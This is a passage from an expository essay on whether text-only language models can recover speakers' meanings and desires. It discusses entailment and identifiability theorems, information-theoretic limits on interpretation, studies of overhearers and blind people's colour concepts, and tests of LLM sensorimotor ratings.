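The same method works on a sensible account. One can reverse all of a person's desires and add an instruction that makes the planner reverse them again before acting. On the sensible account, the stopped driver wants to get away and hints at a bribe because he thinks it might work. On the reversed account, he wants the officer to arrest him but always picks the words least likely to get him arrested. Both accounts predict the same words, and they are almost equally simple.

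These results have a loophole because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express their few extra instructions briefly. However, they only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. Part of their case is that a sensible account would need a lot of detail about human error, such as how much the last digits of a person's social security number affect what they will pay for wine or chocolate. The reversed account is the stronger part of the argument because it doesn't depend on this conjecture.

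People nevertheless agree quite often about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable, that they did not learn from observation alone. A text-only predictor might pick these up indirectly, because novels, court reports and gossip contain many explanations of what people wanted, and it is trained to predict those explanations too. It could learn that readers would describe the driver as hoping to escape a fine, and that hardly anyone would describe him as trying and failing to get arrested. It would then have learned which motives people attribute to each other. Whether the driver has those motives is a separate question, though an interpretivist would think the two questions are nearly the same.

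### What statements of fact reveal about meaning

Meanings raise the same problem as desires. Programmers test their code with assertions, which are checks they expect to pass, such as that x equals 3. A reader who didn't know the programming language could learn from these assertions which expressions have the same value. Ordinary sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" carry similar information. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could infer about meaning from such information.

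The setup is generous to the learner, which can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any textual context and always gets a correct result. The learner must build a representation of each expression from a finite number of these checks. A second program, which cannot run any checks, must then be able to determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

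The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+2" does in arithmetic. Given "2+2", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one with the same value. It reaches the same string for any other expression with the value 4, so the second program only has to check whether two strings are identical.

The learner can fail if values depend on context. Suppose the languages in a family differ only in a secret number, M, which may be infinite, and that programs in these languages check whether some number n is less than M. The learner queries various n up to 1,000, and each is less than M. These answers fit both a language in which M is infinite and one in which M is 1,001, but the check gives different results in the two languages for every n above 1,000. However many queries the learner makes, some such pair of languages will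 fit all the answers. Merrill and colleagues add that the argument would still hold if the answers revealed speakers' intentions instead of the standing meanings of their words.

They acknowledge that they have proved nothing about natural languages. Their standard is also strict, because it allows no mistakes across infinitely many contexts. If n could never exceed a million, the learner could find the relevant range of M in about 20 questions by halving the possibilities each time. A person given only the same answers would do no better than the machine, so the theorem is about finite evidence. It refutes the idea that true statements are always enough to determine meanings, but it leaves open how well a reader could do in practice.

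### Entailment from cooperative writers

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more encouraging result by assuming more about the people who write. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, they showed how a reader could use the probabilities of texts to detect whether one sentence entails another. A sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

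They began with simple writers who choose each sentence at random from all the sentences they believe. With such writers, x entails y exactly when someone who has just written x is as likely to write y next as to write x again. If x entails y, everyone who believes x also believes y and is equally likely to choose either. If it doesn't, some people who write x don't believe y and will never write it, so on average y is less likely than x to come next.

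Real people don't pick truths at random, so the next step was to model writers who follow Grice's principles. These writers prefer sentences that give the reader more information and cost less effort, much like the speaker in the rational speech act model. A sentence that follows from what they have already said gives no information. For these writers, if x entails y, then:

P(x, then y) / P(x, then end) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then end)

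The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x, and the right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. When x entails y, adding y to x is exactly as pointless as saying y twice, so the ratios match. The 2022 proof also covered the converse, that matching ratios imply entailment. A later erratum added an exception, because the ratios can match when y almost contradicts x.

In this way the reader recovers relations between sentences, which are part of the sentences' conventional meaning. The reader learns nothing new about whether a given writer is sincere.

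The test would also require a great deal of text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that someone who only counted texts would need about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to test pairs of four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ to test pairs of ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test needs the probability that someone will say the same thing twice in a row. This happens so rarely that a model gains almost nothing in training by estimating its probability well. In an artificial language with seven utterances and perfectly Gricean writers, however, even a crude statistical model's scores separated entailment from non-entailment better than chance.

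Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on natural English. They took sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment and computed the score with probabilities from a range of models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The score distinguished entailed pairs from the others better than chance in all the general collections, and usually did so better when the model was better at predicting text. The theory implies that people avoid saying what already follows, so entailed sentences should be relatively less probable, but the models gave them a relatively higher probability than other continuations. The predicted direction held for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

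To find out why, Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences in real documents that followed logically from the five sentences before them. About one in 400 sentences did on Wikipedia, and about one in 50 in a collection of news articles. On a conservative estimate, writers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. Some of the examples repeated a point for emphasis, as when a customer complained that his beer came with a lemon and then added that it was not an orange. Others summed up, as when a reviewer described watery oysters at length and then concluded that they were disappointing.

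The researchers first considered that people might repeat themselves in case the reader misses something. A version of the test that allowed for this still gave the opposite of the predicted result. They think it more likely that writers add conclusions because an explanation makes the conclusion easier to take in, though their account doesn't yet predict how each construction will behave. The models' probability estimates may also have been wrong.

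The probabilities partly separated entailment from non-entailment, but human labels were needed to establish which end of the scale meant entailment. A reader using the theory without those labels would have got most of the answers wrong. This problem is similar to the reversed driver but milder, because a better theory of how people write might remove it.

### Identifiability results for next-token prediction

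More recent theorems apply directly to the training of language models. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, suppose that hidden concepts, such as a topic or a sentiment, generate both the text so far and the next token. They prove that a model which predicts perfectly will, under certain conditions, have internal representations of roughly this form:

representation ≈ A × [log P(concepts | text)] + b

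Here A is a fixed table of weights and b is a constant, so the model's internal numbers are a simple transformation of the posterior probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. This is about as close as anyone has come to proving the inferential view's claim about what prediction leads to.

But the approximation is good only when the text comes close to determining the concepts, and Liu and colleagues note that a speaker's intent may influence a sentence without being visible in it. The weights in A also depend on how much a concept's probability varies from one possible next token to another. For the honest speaker and the deceiver, it doesn't vary at all, and working through the formula shows that the representation doesn't distinguish between them. The theorem therefore covers only hidden states that show up in the words, which are the ones that training already rewards a model for tracking.

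Several other results concern whether models that make similar predictions also have similar internal representations. According to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), GPT-type models trained perfectly on infinite data would have the same final representations, apart from a linear transformation such as a rotation or stretching. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* likewise finds that a good summary of the past is fixed only up to a reversible change of coordinates. Real models are imperfect, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models can make very similar predictions with very different representations. So one cannot infer a model's internal account of a writer from its predictions. Even if all good models agreed, their shared account could be wrong, since they could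 all fail to detect the same deceptive writer.

### Cooperation as a premise

The theorem depends heavily on writers being truthful. Suppose they instead choose each sentence at random from those they believe are false. Anyone who believes "I have a cat" is false must also believe "I have two cats" is false, so a writer who has just written the first sentence is as likely to write the second next as to repeat the first. A reader applying the same test as before would wrongly conclude that having a cat entails having two.

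Nothing in the text would expose the mistake, because a community whose members always say the opposite of what they believe produces the same record as an honest community whose sentences have the opposite meanings. Lewis's requirement that Karl be truthful in his own language rules out the first description, and Davidson's principle of charity does much the same. Both philosophers thus assume that speakers in general mostly say what they believe, which is close to what Grice assumed about conversation.

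Inference from text therefore requires part of the cooperative view to be true. If writers did not care about being understood, their words would be poor evidence of their beliefs, and a reader could not tell which states of mind lay behind them. The inferential and cooperative views are thus partly compatible. Supporters of the inferential view can say that cooperation among writers leaves traces in text that a predictor can use, and the 2022 theorem is a precise example.

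They still disagree about what the reader has to do. The theorems don't require the reader to take part in the exchange, only that the writers were trying to inform somebody. Bender and Koller could accept all the theorems and reply that relations between sentences are not yet relations between sentences and the world. The assumption that writers are trying to inform also has to be right in some detail. The writers in the 2024 study were presumably cooperative, but their way of being helpful included saying things that readers could have worked out for themselves.

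## How much of what speakers mean is missing from their words

Cooperative speakers leave out whatever they think their listeners already know. A wife who tells her husband "The door is open" doesn't say which door, because she expects him to know. In *Audience design in meaning and reference*, Clark and Murphy (1982) point out that a theory of reference also has to explain how he knows. Someone who found her sentence in a transcript would have to guess which door she meant.

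People who object that text omits context seldom say how much it omits. The objection matters little if a speaker's words usually leave only one plausible meaning, but a reader who has only the text will often be wrong if the words usually leave ten. Cheng and Cotterell define the omission as a quantity that researchers can try to measure.

### Measuring what context adds

In Cheng and Cotterell's model, a speaker in a context C intends a meaning M and chooses an utterance U that suits both. The listener shares the context and infers M from U and C, but a reader of text alone has only U.

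*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits, the same unit as the training score. The entropy H(M|U) is the average score of a reader who sees the words U and gives every possible meaning M its correct probability. Suppose a message reads "I'm here", and four meanings are equally likely: the sender wants someone to open the front door, she wants someone to come down to her car, she has landed safely, or she has found her seat at the theatre. The words leave 2 bits of uncertainty. A friend who knows that she was driving to his flat can rule out the airport and the theatre, which leaves two equally likely meanings, or 1 bit.

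The general formula is:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has both the words and the context. The second, called mutual information, is the uncertainty that the context removes. If the context always leaves two equally likely meanings, as it did for the friend, each term accounts for 1 of the 2 bits.

Cheng and Cotterell assume that the first term is generally small because people mostly understand each other. If so, context could remove nearly all the uncertainty that the words leave. By contrast, no available evidence could distinguish the honest speaker from the well-disguised deceiver.

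The assumption is less safe for single remarks than for whole conversations. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes an experiment in which a student handed people on the Stanford campus a photograph of four types of flower and asked, "How would you describe the colour of this flower?" When one flower stood out slightly, 55% of people described it at once and the rest asked which one he meant. When no flower stood out, only 15% described one. Even with the photograph and the speaker in front of them, most of these people could not tell which flower he meant without asking. Cheng and Cotterell's model covers only a single remark from speaker to listener, so it leaves out clarifying questions like these.

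### A limit on any reader

From these quantities Cheng and Cotterell derive an upper limit on how often anyone could identify the intended meaning from the words. If p is the probability of being right and |M| is the number of possible meanings, then:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. Since p appears on both sides of the inequality, finding the largest value that satisfies it takes trial and error or a computer.

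The formula is a version of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose a reader has guessed a meaning and a helper must tell him the right one. The helper first says whether the guess was right, which takes H₂(p) bits on average. If it was wrong, the helper also says which of the other meanings is right, which takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. Together these messages remove all the reader's uncertainty, so they must average at least H(M|U) bits. This limits how often the reader can be right, because if he were right too often, the messages would average fewer bits than that.

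Suppose an utterance has 8 possible meanings, and its words leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty about which one the speaker intends. If a reader picks the right meaning 75% of the time, telling him whether he is right takes about 0.81 bits on average. In the quarter of cases where he is wrong, identifying the right meaning among the other 7 takes up to 2.81 bits, which averages to at most 0.70 bits across all cases. The total is 1.51 bits, almost exactly the uncertainty to be removed. Higher accuracy would bring the total below 1.5 bits, so no reader can be right more than about 75% of the time.

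Most readers left with 1.5 bits of uncertainty about eight possible meanings would guess right less than 75% of the time. They can reach 75% only if one meaning has a probability of about 75% and the other seven share the rest equally. If the words instead leave three candidates with probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, the uncertainty is still 1.5 bits, but the best guess is right only half the time.

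The limit applies to every program, because a program's internal representation of an utterance is computed from the utterance and cannot contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does. It would apply even to a perfect learner with infinite training text, and to a model trained on photographs or human ratings, if that model received only the words to interpret.

A person who received only the words would face the same limit. The theorem compares having the context with not having it, so it is no evidence that people are better than programs at interpreting the same bare sentence. Cheng and Cotterell go further and say that the limit restricts what a system can *learn* about meaning from text. This is true in the sense that no training can teach a program to do what the evidence doesn't permit. But a program could learn everything about what such a message usually means,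 namely the probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, and still be wrong half the time about what a particular sender meant.

### Tests on artificial languages, Mandarin and colours

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the limit on invented languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each had a fixed meaning. The other five worked like the word "tomorrow", which refers to a different day depending on when it is said. A listener could determine the exact meaning of these five symbols if given the context, but could infer nothing about it from the symbols alone. They made six languages that used the context-dependent symbols to different extents, and trained small networks to guess meanings from symbols alone.

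The networks did better in languages with more of the fixed symbols, and none exceeded the limit. The limit is a theorem, so a network could have exceeded it only by luck or through an error in the experiment. The limit can also be well above the best achievable accuracy. When speakers use fixed symbols 60% of the time, the best strategy is to get all of those right and guess among ten meanings for the rest. This gives an accuracy of 64%, while the formula puts the limit at about 80%.

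The second test used Mandarin, in which speakers can leave out a pronoun that is obvious in context. For example, "have chewing gum?" can mean "do *you* have chewing gum?" The researchers took about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, each with one pronoun that was either spoken or dropped. Speakers had dropped it in 20.3% of the lines. The researchers used a sample of 50,000 lines to train classifiers to identify the pronoun from the internal states of six language models, three of which had also learned from images. Every model received only the line of text.

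A simple rule that copies the pronoun if it is stated and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time. The models were not much better, and all stayed below a calculated limit of about 94%. The rule gets every stated pronoun right, so an overall score of 85% means it recovered only about a quarter of the dropped ones. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that viewers recover the rest from what they see and know of the characters.

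That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers did not ask Chinese readers to interpret the same isolated lines, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the models and how much from the lines. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers accept that better ones might come closer to the limit. They appear to have calculated that limit from thirteen forms (the twelve pronouns and the gap left by a dropped one), whereas the models saw the whole line. The rest of the line can help, as when a question makes "you" more likely than "I", so a good enough reader of whole lines might exceed 94%.

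The third test used a game in which two people see the same three coloured chips and one describes a chip for the other to pick. Cheng and Cotterell gave models only the descriptions, such as "Darkish red", from 38,975 successful rounds and trained a decoder to locate each colour in a three-dimensional space based on human vision. They scaled each dimension to run from 0 to 1 and counted an answer as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the true colour. The calculated limit on accuracy was 70%, and every model scored below it. The human listeners had an easier task because they only had to choose among three chips.

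The 70% is better read as an estimate than as a proven limit, because the proof for continuous meanings has a gap. The proof divides the colour space into regions, one around each reference colour, and assumes that any answer close enough to the true colour will fall in the same region. This can fail near a border. If a description fits two almost identical shades on opposite sides of a border, an answer halfway between them is close to both but doesn't show which region the speaker's shade is in. The researchers also used the errors of a classifier built on a language model to estimate how much uncertainty the descriptions leave, and a better judge of colour words might find less.

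### Surrounding text and the situation

The context in Cheng and Cotterell's formula includes the earlier conversation, which a language model normally sees. In the Mandarin test, the models did not receive the previous subtitle, which presumably contained some of the missing information.

The philosopher Christoph Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, distinguishes context from *co-text*, an older linguistic term for the text surrounding a word. Context in the broad sense also includes the situation, the purpose of the exchange, and the experiences and culture of the people involved. Durt thinks that much confusion about whether models "understand context" comes from treating co-text as if it were all of context.

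The distinction is easy to add to the formula. If T is the surrounding text and S is the rest of the context, then:

I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;S|U,T)

The first term on the right is what the surrounding text reveals about the meaning. The second is what only the situation can add beyond that, and it is the term that matters for a model with access to the whole exchange. In the example of 8 meanings and 1.5 bits, if earlier messages remove 1 bit, the remaining half a bit allows an accuracy of up to about 94% instead of 75%.

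Text can also supply some of the information that would otherwise come from the situation. In another experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, Sam showed people a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then the American president, beside his budget director, David Stockman. When Sam asked, "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80% answered that it was Reagan and nobody said Stockman. When he asked, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", 20% said Stockman and nobody said Reagan. Everyone else asked which man he meant.

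Both questions use the phrase "this man", but the first presupposes that the man is familiar and the second that he is not. People needed the photograph to know who the candidates were, and the wording helped them choose one. A reader with a caption naming the two men could reason the same way without the picture.

Durt denies that models understand either text or context. He thinks it is more useful to ask how far processing co-text (the surrounding words) can make up for the missing context, and he concludes that it can do so remarkably well. People write in situations, so patterns in their writing reflect patterns in those situations. But he offers no measurements and doubts that any description could capture a whole context.

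He also holds that a camera would give a model only more co-text, because its signals would just be more data to the model. This makes the term too broad to be useful here. Whatever the signal is called, a camera could show a model which door is open, and that would remove uncertainty about what the wife meant. Having this information would not settle whether the model understood her.

### How people manage with words alone

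People can read the same bare words that a model receives, so how well they infer what a speaker means gives some idea of how much of that meaning is in the words. Sarcasm is a hard case because a sarcastic speaker may use exactly the same words as a sincere one. Durt's example is "This is a very insightful paper", which could be praise or an insult.

In a 2005 study by the psychologist Justin Kruger and his colleagues, participants sent a partner serious and sarcastic statements on everyday topics, either by e-mail or in a voice recording. The partner had to say which were which. Listeners were right about three quarters of the time, while e-mail readers did only a little better than the half expected from guessing. The senders had expected their partners to get nearly four fifths right by either method. Kruger and colleagues attributed the e-mail senders' overconfidence to egocentrism,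 meaning that people hear their own tone as they write and find it hard to imagine reading the message without it.

In this experiment, most of the difference between a serious remark and a sarcastic one was in the voice. But the readers saw isolated statements from people who had been told which tone to adopt. In a real e-mail, the surrounding text could restore some of the missing tone, for example by listing the mistakes in a paper the sender had called insightful. The senders' overconfidence may matter more for language models, because someone who writes to a chatbot may leave out just as much without noticing.

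Words are much more informative in studies of *empathic accuracy*, which is how well people can tell what someone else was thinking or feeling at a given moment. Researchers film a person in conversation, then ask that person to watch the recording and write down the thoughts and feelings they remember having. Other people watch the recording and guess those thoughts and feelings, and researchers score how closely the guesses match what the person wrote.

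Paul Gesn and William Ickes (1999) gave guessers different versions of recorded therapy sessions. People who heard only the sound did nearly as well as people who had both sound and picture. Others saw the picture and heard filtered voices that kept the tone but not the words, and they did much worse. Judith Hall and Marianne Schmid Mast (2007) added a group who read only a transcript, and also found that the words contributed most to accuracy. The sound of the voice added something, and people who watched silent video still did better than chance. Guessers relied more on the words to infer thoughts and more on what they could see to infer feelings.

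These results favour the inferential view more than one might expect, because they concern thoughts that the speaker may not have expressed. A transcript of someone talking about her problems apparently contains a good deal of evidence about what else is on her mind. But the transcript's readers were people with a lifetime of experience talking to others, so the results do not show that a program trained only on text could use that evidence.

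Even with the full recording, guessers miss much of what the person was thinking. The remaining uncertainty, H(M|U,C), may be small when M is what the speaker meant to convey and large when M is everything on her mind. Cheng and Cotterell assume that context removes nearly all uncertainty about what she meant to convey. Supporters of the inferential view often make claims about everything on her mind, where much uncertainty remains even for a reader who has all the words and can see her.

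### Overhearing every word

E-mails and transcripts leave out a speaker's voice or face, but people can miss some of what a speaker means even when they hear the whole conversation. In an experiment published in 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark gave each person in groups of three strangers the same twelve abstract figures. One person described the figures so that a second could put them in the right order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. The third person listened and tried to arrange the figures too. These overhearers heard every word but still made more mistakes than the people being addressed.

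The figures were *tangrams*, geometric shapes that look vaguely like people or animals, and a name for one means little by itself. Clark and Bangerter report that different people called the same figure "the rice bag", "the whale", "the complacent one" and "the stretched-out stop sign". In an earlier experiment of the same kind, the person describing the figures used 42 words per figure in the first round and 10 by the sixth. The later descriptions were shorter because the pair had already agreed how to see each figure.

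Some of Schober and Clark's overhearers began listening only after the pair had settled on names for the figures, and they understood less than those who listened from the start. The latecomers mostly lacked the earlier talk, which a full transcript would have given them. Their difficulty is therefore a reason to give a model the whole conversation, not evidence that text is insufficient.

It is harder to explain by missing context why the overhearers who listened from the start did worse. They had the same figures and heard the same words as the addressees, and the people they listened to had no private history to draw on. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) take the overhearers' disadvantage as support for the theory that a speaker and an addressee establish together what a description refers to. Unlike an overhearer, an addressee can keep the speaker from moving on until a description makes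 sense. If that theory is right, a listener can have nearly all the information in U and C and still do worse because they take no part in the conversation, which an analysis of missing context would not detect.

*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) counts people who listen later as eavesdroppers. A program trained on transcripts is an eavesdropper in this sense, and it is usually worse off than Schober and Clark's overhearers because it also lacks the figures the speakers were discussing.

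### Context that is written down elsewhere

Defenders of text-only predictors can reply that context missing from one text is often present in another, but whether this helps depends on the kind of context. Clark and Bangerter divide common ground into two types. *Communal* common ground is what people can take for granted because they belong to the same community. Two strangers who discover they both teach at the University of Illinois can refer to "the stadium" without explaining which one. *Personal* common ground comes from experiences people have shared, such as an earlier conversation or a cup of coffee they can both see.

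Other texts are a good source of the communal kind. A program could learn which stadium the professors mean from newspapers, maps and university websites. It could also learn the everyday knowledge that writers expect nearly everyone to have. In one experiment that Clark and Bangerter report, people read that Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car, and then that the beer was warm. They took about 200 milliseconds longer to read the second sentence than people who had read that Horace got some beer out of the car, apparently because they had to infer that the supplies included beer. A program could learn to make the same inference from what people have written about picnics.

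A text-only predictor also benefits from the way speakers adapt to their audience. Clark and Bangerter criticise earlier theories for assuming that people refer to things as if they were writing to distant readers. The criticism is fair for conversation, but people who write books and encyclopedias do have distant readers, and so have reason to explain what those readers can't see. A model trained mainly on such text learns from some of the writing that omits least. The amount of meaning missing from words therefore varies within English, and will be small in an encyclopedia and large in messages between a married couple.

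Cheng and Cotterell's formula shows the limit of this reply. H(M|U) is the uncertainty that remains for a reader who already knows how often each meaning goes with each utterance. General knowledge from other texts helps a program become that reader, which brings its accuracy closer to the maximum that H(M|U) allows. To raise that maximum, the program needs information about the particular occasion. Reading everything ever written about break-ups would help a program understand why someone might avoid a former boyfriend, but it still wouldn't know that one of the bicycles outside the library in Tomasello's example belongs to him.

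Sometimes there is also a record of the occasion. If a minister makes an obscure remark in parliament, the next day's newspapers may explain what had happened that morning and whom she was attacking. There is usually no such record for two friends on their way to a library. One of them may have described the bicycle in a message or a diary, but close friends never have reason to write down most of what they know about each other, because both were there.

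Transcripts usually leave out gestures. Clark and Bangerter argue that referring to something normally involves indicating it as well as describing it. When someone points and says "that building", a transcript includes her words but not where she pointed. A customer in a bookshop may put a book on the counter to show that she wants to buy it, and the transcript will be blank. Novels often describe such gestures, so a predictor trained only on text can learn what they are for, but it can't learn from a novel which building this speaker was pointing at.

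Some speakers leave out context so that other people won't understand. In Clark and Bangerter's example, June tells David, "You know who has just arrived," so that he will know whom she means but bystanders will not. A program reading her words is in the same position as the bystanders unless June or David later writes down who it was.

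## Whether descriptions can stand in for experience

June could later write down who had arrived, and a program that read her note could identify whom she meant. It is harder to see how anyone could explain "sour" in writing to a reader who has never tasted anything. This reader could learn from more sentences that lemons are sour, that old milk turns sour, and that sour things make people wince. Critics of text-only predictors think that a reader with only such sentences would still not know what people who have tasted a lemon are talking about.

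### Direct and indirect grounding

Harnad's solution to the problem of the Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary is that people learn some words through direct contact with things. A child who can already recognise horses and stripes, and knows the words for them, can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) calls the first kind of learning direct sensorimotor grounding and the second indirect verbal grounding, and he argues that the second depends on the first. The problem applies only to words that refer to something, such as "cat". A word like "if" doesn't refer to anything, though rules can describe its use. Harnad estimates that at least 95% of the words in a vocabulary refer to something.

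Not all of those words need direct contact. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks in which each word links to the words it helps define. They found that about 1% of the words would be enough to define all the others, directly or through a chain of definitions. So the toehold that Bender and Michael discussed could be small. But on Harnad's account that 1% still requires direct contact, and a text-only predictor has no direct contact with anything.

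The mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that any collection of things can be organised to have a given structure, provided there are enough of them. He was answering Bertrand Russell, who had suggested that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning which relations hold between things and not what the things or relations are in themselves. If Newman was right, this would be almost no knowledge at all. His argument has since been applied to language models, where it is the classic objection to the idea that the relations between words are so intricate that only one set of things in the world could fit them.

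Suppose a learner knows four words and three statements: hot things are hotter than warm things, warm things are hotter than cool things, and cool things are hotter than cold things. Here are two ways to assign the words to objects:

| Word | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| hot | fresh tea (80°C) | ice water (2°C) |
| warm | a bath (40°C) | a swimming pool (25°C) |
| cool | a swimming pool (25°C) | a bath (40°C) |
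| cold | ice water (2°C) | fresh tea (80°C) |

In the first assignment, "hotter than" has its ordinary meaning, and in the second it means "lower in temperature than". All three statements are true either way. They would also be true of four pebbles in a row if "hotter than" meant "to the left of". Adding a sentence about steam or ice doesn't help, because it adds words that someone could reassign too.

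The trick works only because we are free to decide what "hotter than" stands for. David Lewis, replying to a similar argument by Hilary Putnam, proposed that words refer to natural properties and relations where possible. That would rule out the pebbles, since temperature is a more natural property than position in a particular row. But it would not rule out the reversed assignment, because being colder is just as natural as being hotter.

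A second source of information could rule out the reversed assignment. Suppose the learner has a thermometer and assumes that the more differently people write about two words, the further apart the temperatures are. If people write about "hot" and "warm" more differently than about "cool" and "cold", only the first assignment fits, because it puts the first pair 40 degrees apart and the second pair 23, while the reversed assignment swaps those gaps. If the four temperatures were evenly spaced, both assignments would still fit. So a learner with text and some measurements of the world has a much better chance than one with only text, provided that the pattern is lopsided enough.

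### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth are the nearest human case to a reader who has only descriptions, at least for colour. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny, quoted by the National Eye Institute (2021), describes a common intuition, going back to John Locke, that a blind person could learn as an arbitrary fact that marigolds are yellow but would lack any deeper understanding of colour.

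In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer, Bedny and colleagues found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Blind participants expected two bananas to have the same colour, and their explanations resembled those of sighted people. They also made similar inferences about unfamiliar objects, based on what kind of thing each object was. Barratt, summarising the study for the British Psychological Society, considers it almost certain that this knowledge comes from language.

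Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that the colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts. They even seem to pick up from language some associations that nobody teaches deliberately. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

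Blind and sighted people's concepts differ mostly in the details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they did not use colour to sort them into groups, apparently because they did not find it useful.

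Some of the largest differences between blind and sighted people are in how they judge animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* finds that the two groups disagree more about how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than about how similar a swamp is to a bay. However, sighted people also disagree among themselves about how similar animals are. People in industrial societies tend to compare animals by appearance, while experts and people who live close to nature pay more attention to behavior and habitat. Someone whose judgments differ from the average sighted person's therefore doesn't necessarily know less.

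These studies show that language can make up for much of one missing sense, but not that it could make up for the absence of all the senses. A blind person knows from touch and hearing what it is for an object to have a perceptible property, and has spent a lifetime asking people questions. Harnad could accept all these results as cases of indirect grounding by people who have plenty of direct grounding in other senses.

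### How well models rate the senses

Language models allow a more extreme test. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models with people on about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant or exciting they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through moving each of five body parts.

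The developers of GPT-3.5 and PaLM had pretrained them on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Xu and colleagues gave each model nearly the same instructions as the human participants and compared the order in which models and people ranked the words. The following correlations for the two OpenAI models come from the published study and from a preprint of it, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*:

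| What people rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad the thing is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much they experience it with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with each other about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than they agreed among themselves. Each of the two text-pretrained models rated words on seven general qualities, meaning ones not tied to a sense or movement. In 6 of these 14 comparisons, the researchers found no evidence that the model did worse than a person. In all 22 comparisons on senses and movements, they found evidence that it did. GPT-4 did much better. They found evidence that it did worse than a person on none of the seven general qualities, two of the six senses and three of the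 five body parts.

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the ratings closely connected with sight. The strength of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much each rating improved, compared with about 26% for Google's two models. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from images helped, which is plausible, but the models in each pair also differed in many other ways that their developers did not disclose. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, which does not take images, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may achieve much of the same improvement.

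A low score may also mean that a model has the relevant knowledge but uses the rating scale badly. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), people rated the taste of "lemon" at 4.45 on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave it 4.49, while the smaller Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01, though Gemma could probably complete a sentence about how lemons taste.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training would help. They trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words for the senses and bodily movement, then compared its judgements with people's on 1,572 words. They measured how similar the words were to one another across all the senses and movements, and the correlation between the model's similarities and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation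 on the English words to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings of bodily movement also improved.

Ratings of some words can't contain much information about how the things named by other words smell or sound. The model probably already had much of this information and learned to express it as ratings. That weakens the case that models lack sensory knowledge, but it doesn't show that the knowledge came from text, because GPT-4o-mini also accepts images.

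People and language models still differ on tests without a rating scale. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which participants list the properties of a concept, such as an emotion. It found a large and consistent gap between people and 21 language models in how they ground abstract concepts. A model may answer correctly when asked whether embarrassment makes people feel hot, but not mention heat when asked what embarrassment is.

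### Programs that never run

Bender and Koller proposed two stricter tests. In one, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no information about what any program does, and must predict a program's output. They admit that this seems "patently unfair" but say that is the point. Someone who knows what Java code means can execute it, but the code itself doesn't show how.

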